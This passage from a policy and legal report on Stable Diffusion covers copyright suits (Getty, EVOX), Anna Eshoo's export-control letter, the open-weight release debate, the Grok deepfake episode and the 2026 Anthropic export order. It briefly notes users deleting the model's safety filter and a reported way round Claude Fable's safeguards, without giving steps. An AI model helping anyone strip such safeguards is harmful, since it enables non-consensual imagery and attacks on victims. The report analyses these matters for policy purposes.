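The judge also accepted that downloading the weights to a computer in the UK counted as importing them, but found that using DreamStudio did not, because the model stayed on servers abroad. If Getty had been right about the meaning of "infringing copy", Stability AI could therefore have been liable for the later versions it offered for download, but not for running the same models as an online service.

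The judgment leaves open what happens when a claimant can prove memorisation. Smith had no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's works. In 2026 a Munich court did have such evidence in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against the song generator Suno. The court held that the model contained copies because people could get the original songs back out of it, and compared it to an MP3 file, which also discards some detail. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) presents this as a direct contradiction of the Getty ruling. The judgments do describe models very differently, but the difference in evidence may explain much of the difference in outcome.

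Getty had some success on trade marks. Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with a Getty or iStock watermark (iStock is a Getty brand) because so many of its training images carried the same mark. The law firm CMS describes the win as narrow, covering isolated past examples of iStock watermarks and, for version 2.1, Getty Images watermarks. Smith rejected the claim that Stability AI had taken unfair advantage of Getty's reputation, partly because customers would not want watermarked pictures.

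Both sides asked to appeal. On 16 December 2025, in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright question, which she called "novel and important". She refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trade marks. The company could still ask the Court of Appeal directly, as The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* points out.

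Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed Getty's appeal, which the Court of Appeal scheduled for the week of 9 November 2026. No decision was known by early December. The appeal cannot revive the claim over training. Getty is suing Stability AI separately in the United States.

### EVOX v. Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt

In July 2026 the car photography company EVOX Productions sued Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt in a federal court in California. It alleges that the LAION datasets behind Stable Diffusion included about 104,000 of its photographs. On 12 October, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt each asked the court to dismiss the case, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

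Stability AI argues that training a general-purpose image model on the photographs was fair use. It also says EVOX sued too late. The time limit is three years, and both the model and the LAION datasets had been public since at least October 2022. If the court agrees that the suit was late, other artists and photographers who have not yet sued over the training of the 2022 model may also have missed the deadline.

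The company's answer on the generated pictures resembles the reply to Rutkowski. It says EVOX is trying to protect a "look", made up of white backgrounds, lighting and camera height, which copyright does not cover. It also says that users make the pictures, and that under the intent test the Supreme Court set in *Cox v. Sony*, it is not responsible if they infringe. The artists in the Andersen case may be able to counter that last argument, since they allege that Stability AI designed the model to help users infringe.

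Runway and DeviantArt make similar arguments and add that they did not train the model. Runway's denial revives the question of who made Stable Diffusion, since Esser helped develop the method and the company released version 1.5.

The defendants have given notice of a hearing on 11 January 2027. Fair use often depends on disputed facts, especially about harm to the market, so the judge may decline to rule on it before the parties have exchanged evidence. Whether EVOX sued within the time limit is easier to decide early, because it depends mainly on when EVOX could have discovered the copying.

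## Anna Eshoo's letter and the argument over open release

On 20 September 2022, four weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release, Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, wrote to two White House officials, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan and Alondra Nelson, acting director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. She urged them to use any powers they had to address this release and "similar unsafe releases". The only power she named was export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information to foreigners. The letter's date comes from Vote Smart, an archive of politicians' statements.

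### Eshoo's argument

Eshoo began by contrasting DALL-E 2, whose use OpenAI restricted, with Stable Diffusion, which anyone could use "without any hard restrictions". In practice she was right, since a user could switch off the safety filter by editing the code. She went too far in adding that Stability AI had taken "no discernable steps" against misuse, because she then mentioned the licence and the filter herself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described both precautions the same month and noted that people had quickly built versions without the filter.

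Eshoo's complaint is stronger if it means Stability AI took no effective steps. OpenAI had reported filtering sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data, according to Kamachee and colleagues, and users cannot undo that filtering by deleting a line of code. Stability AI did the same for Stable Diffusion 2, two months after the letter, though there is no known evidence that the letter prompted it.

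She then argued that misuse was predictable and immediate. She cited generated pictures of violently beaten Asian women, which people had posted in chat rooms, and threads of pornography on 4chan, some of it showing real people. Passos's warning two weeks before the release supports her claim that misuse was predictable, although the warning became public only through the Getty case.

Eshoo also accused the company of giving directions for misuse. Mostaque had told users of the Stable Diffusion chat server who wanted to make NSFW or offensive pictures to "make it on your own GPUs when the model is released", and had said which graphics cards would work. He may have been trying to keep such pictures off the company's own service, and most pornography is legal. But his advice shows that he expected people to use the downloaded model to make pictures the company would not host.

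Eshoo wrote that nobody could know how many illegal images people had made with the model, because it ran on private computers. She thought it "plausible and probable" that they included sexual images of children. The total is still unknown, but researchers have since learned a good deal from model-sharing sites and forums. Thorn's findings about version 1.5 support her guess about images of children.

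Eshoo's claim about motive is the weakest part of her letter. She cited reports that Stability AI was in talks to raise money and had released the model soon after training it, and she said careless developers should not profit. The talks gave the company a reason to hurry, but they do not prove that this was why it released the model.

Finally, Eshoo compared AI models to nuclear information and materials, which are "dual-use" because they can produce either energy or atrocities. Models are a poor match for nuclear materials, because uranium is scarce and a model file is easy to copy. They are more like technical information, which export law already covered. But export controls exist mainly to protect national security, and most of the harms she listed fell on individuals.

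There is no known public reply from Sullivan or Nelson, and no known federal action against the 2022 release.

### Could export controls have stopped the release?

Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on dual-use exports, exempts software that its makers have published. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) links this exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. Stable Diffusion's weights had been free to download for a month when Eshoo wrote, so the exemption very probably applied.

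The government could have tried to control the next release by requiring a licence before publication, but it would have faced the constitutional objection that officials may not normally decide what people can publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

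Stability AI was British and the CompVis group was German, so a US rule would have been easier to enforce against the American websites that hosted the files than against the people who made them.

No rule could have brought the files back, because nobody can recall open weights after release (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). For example, Runway deleted its copy of version 1.5 in August 2024, but the next month David Evan Harris, a policy adviser at the University of California, Berkeley, told a Senate subcommittee that companies such as Hugging Face had still not taken down other copies (Axios, 2024).

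### The case for release

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published an early reply to Eshoo, *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI*, on 10 October 2022. Its author, Ryan Khurana, was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, a company that sold generative AI products. He argued that the law should punish people after they misuse a general-purpose tool, and should leave the toolmaker alone unless it designed the tool for harm. He wrote that nobody restricts Photoshop even though some people make grotesque pictures with it.

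This familiar and sensible principle depends on finding the culprit, and a victim may never learn who made an image on a private computer. The law at the time also gave adult victims of deepfakes limited help. The DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill to strengthen their right to sue, had passed the Senate but not the House by September 2024.

Khurana's other argument was about access. Within two months, developers had built many new products on Stability AI's cheap online service, and others had used the open code to recreate features of DALL-E 2 at much lower cost. He feared that Eshoo's approach would leave large technology firms as gatekeepers and thought the era of "whoever owns the most compute wins" was ending.

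Stability AI's own comments cast doubt on that last prediction. In its 2024 *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the company wrote that most developers lack the resources to train a new base model, and cited OpenAI's figure of $100 million for GPT-4. Open weights let small developers adapt a model that a richer organisation has paid to train. By February 2024, according to the company's count, 1,417 outside developers had published 2,036 variants of SDXL on Hugging Face, but they still depended on Stability AI to release the next base model.

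Mostaque made the company's case for open models in a written statement to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 (Stability AI, 2023). He wrote that outsiders can inspect an open model for faults, and that new companies can compete without training one from scratch. He also argued that a bank or public agency can run its own copy without sending confidential data to a supplier. He compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs many of the world's servers.

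He also conceded that "extremely powerful models" might need extra safeguards and that governments might ask cloud companies to report very large training runs. He said Stability AI was now removing potentially unsafe images from its training data, which supports Eshoo's view that a developer can act against misuse before release.

The history of Stable Diffusion supports the argument about inspection well. Thiel could look for abuse images because LAION had published its list of training images, and Carlini and colleagues could generate 175 million test pictures because they had the weights. Outsiders had neither for DALL-E 2. But much of this work relied on the public list, and a company can release weights without one. The researchers also found the problems after people had downloaded the model.

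Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) are more cautious than Khurana on the concentration of power. They agree that openness brings in start-ups and independent researchers, but warn that technology giants can use it to entrench themselves and rival states can use it to save years of work. They reject the choice between "open" and "closed" because a developer can share some parts of a system and withhold others.

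### Marginal risk

Khurana's remark about Photoshop raises the question of what a release should be compared with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Their framework asks researchers to:

- identify the threat and who poses it;
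- describe the risk and the defences that would exist without open models;
- give evidence of the added risk;
- consider how easily people could defend against it.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its framework to Graphika's 2023 study of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), the source of the figure of 24 million visitors. It found that Graphika had clearly identified the threat and shown that open models were driving the growth of these services. It gave the study only partial credit for evidence of marginal risk, because Graphika had not examined existing defences or compared open models with closed ones or with Photoshop.

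That assessment concerns the quality of one study and does not mean the added risk was small. Kamachee and colleagues have since made some of the missing comparison, and their findings on older tools and DALL-E 2 make a fairly strong case that open release substantially increased the risk of sexual deepfakes.

Nobody can measure how much harm Stability AI could have prevented by withholding Stable Diffusion. CompVis had already published the weights of an earlier model, and another group might have released a model as good as Stable Diffusion within months. In that case, withholding it would have prevented less of the harm.

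In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, which had received comments from Stability AI, published a report on open weights. It considered options including staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually while checking for harm, and government approval before publication. *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, by Meyer and Tsang, explains that the agency recommended gathering more evidence before regulating open models, without ruling out later restrictions.

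Stability AI's staged release in August 2022 lasted only twelve days, and the model still leaked. A longer trial would have given the company more time to find problems but also increased the risk of a leak.

### Eshoo's later positions

Eshoo wrote to the same two offices again on 18 October 2022, about biological weapons. She cited her Stable Diffusion letter as a warning about models released without safeguards, according to DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP*. She was now also concerned that people could use models built to find medicines to design lethal molecules. TIME reported that she later introduced a bill under which health officials would study how AI could help someone develop a dangerous virus.

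In August 2024, Eshoo sided with open developers over SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required its developer to test whether it could cause catastrophic harm and to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. On 15 August, Eshoo and seven other California Democrats in Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do", as Roll Call (2024) reported.

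Four days later Eshoo and her colleague Zoe Lofgren wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) called openness "critical to the transparency and safety of these systems" and warned that the bill would push developers towards closed models. They also thought the bill would achieve little, because Californians could download models published in other states.

State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had already answered one common objection in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). He told Lofgren that the shutdown requirement covered only models in a developer's possession, so it no longer applied once the developer had released the weights. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

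Eshoo's emphasis had clearly changed between 2022, when she blamed a developer for what its users did, and 2024, when she stressed how little a developer can control them. The two positions do not quite contradict each other. SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic harm from much larger models and would not have covered Stable Diffusion, whose 150,000 chip-hours of training would have cost $1.5 million even at $10 an hour. She and Lofgren also named nonconsensual pornography among the demonstrable harms they wanted lawmakers to target instead.

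Their point about state borders also counts against Eshoo's 2022 proposal. If a Californian law cannot keep out a model published in another state, US export controls cannot keep out one published in Munich either.

### The argument that it is too late

Some people extend this reasoning and argue that once one capable model is freely available, safeguards on later models are pointless, because anyone who wants to misuse AI will use the unprotected one. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it.

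Kamachee and colleagues reply that safeguards can reduce harm without stopping everyone. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and some will give up if the easy tools disappear. They compare this with online piracy. Pirated films remain available to anyone determined to find them, yet one study they cite found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. They add that early releases shape what users and other developers see as normal.

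The piracy comparison is helpful but imperfect. Someone who wants another pirated film has to search again, but one copy of a model can make any number of images, and one skilled developer can build an app for thousands of unskilled users. Many users also went back from version 2 to version 1.5, which gives the sceptics some support.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image model from 2022, and having it does not give anyone a good video generator. Developers can decide again what to release with each new capability. The makers of the 4chan videos that Cui and colleagues studied mostly needed a newer model, Wan. The argument that it is too late for safeguards is therefore strongest when a new model can do no more than the models people already have.

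Developers have so far made little visible use of these chances. Kamachee and colleagues found that none of the developers of ten popular open-weight video models reported training the finished model to resist making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), or releasing it in stages. Better methods are emerging. In one experiment they cite, researchers removed an image model's ability to make sexual pictures, and the change withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on such pictures, though a determined user could train for longer.

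### Grok and the limits of closed models

Eshoo held up OpenAI's closed model as the responsible alternative, but keeping a model's weights private does not prevent abuse. In late December 2025, users of Grok, xAI's closed model, began using its image-editing feature on a large scale to make sexual images of people without their consent. At the peak, on 8 January 2026, a researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour.

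xAI had deliberately allowed Grok to make sexual videos, so the episode says more about the company's choices than about closed models in general. Even so, Grok had looked less troubling shortly before. In a sample of Reddit posts from November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found that it accounted for 12.7% of the discussion of video models in sexual forums, but about 22% in ordinary ones. Wan and Stable Video Diffusion, both open, were more prominent in the sexual forums.

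The owner of a closed model can change it for everyone at once. X, Musk's social network, limited some of the images after a public backlash, though Grok could still make them. Stability AI could not change downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion. Keeping the weights private gives a company the means to stop abuse, but regulators or courts still have to force it to act if it won't do so voluntarily.

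Arkansas's Act 827 of April 2025 covers both kinds of developer. It lets the attorney general sue the maker of an image generator that someone used for deepfakes if the maker lacked "reasonable safeguards". This is close to Eshoo's original complaint. The outcome for an open model may depend on whether a judge thinks a filter that users can delete is a reasonable safeguard.

### Export controls on AI models

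In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of some advanced AI models on the US export control list. It exempted published weights because officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation", as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) recounts.

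On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Officials feared that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help with cyberattacks, while Anthropic said the flaws were minor. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) identified this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

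Export law is hard to apply here. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest target for export controls, but Anthropic's weights never left its servers. Users only sent questions and received answers, and the Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether that counts as an export. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce then eased the restriction on Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, Tech Policy Press reported, and both models were available again by 1 July.

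The government applied the power Eshoo had named to models that their owner could still withdraw, but there is no sign that it was following her proposal. Commerce cited rules on military intelligence and emerging technology, and was concerned about hacking. Eshoo's biosecurity letter and Harris's testimony referred directly to Stable Diffusion. SB 1047, the Arkansas law and the Anthropic order raise similar questions about a developer's responsibility, but no known evidence links any of them to the 2022 release.

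Federal policy remains unclear. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that the action against Anthropic had in effect turned the voluntary system into licensing. The administration had not published the framework by October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

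Open models became part of this dispute over the summer, after some officials suggested restricting Chinese ones. AI companies campaigned against the restrictions. An August article in Just Security warned that shutting down American open-weight development would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models instead. An article in Tech Policy Press agreed that a ban would be a mistake but argued that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks, just as developers of closed ones do.

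*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if the government applies them at the right points, since developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. For a model like Stable Diffusion, any control on the weights themselves would have to come before publication.
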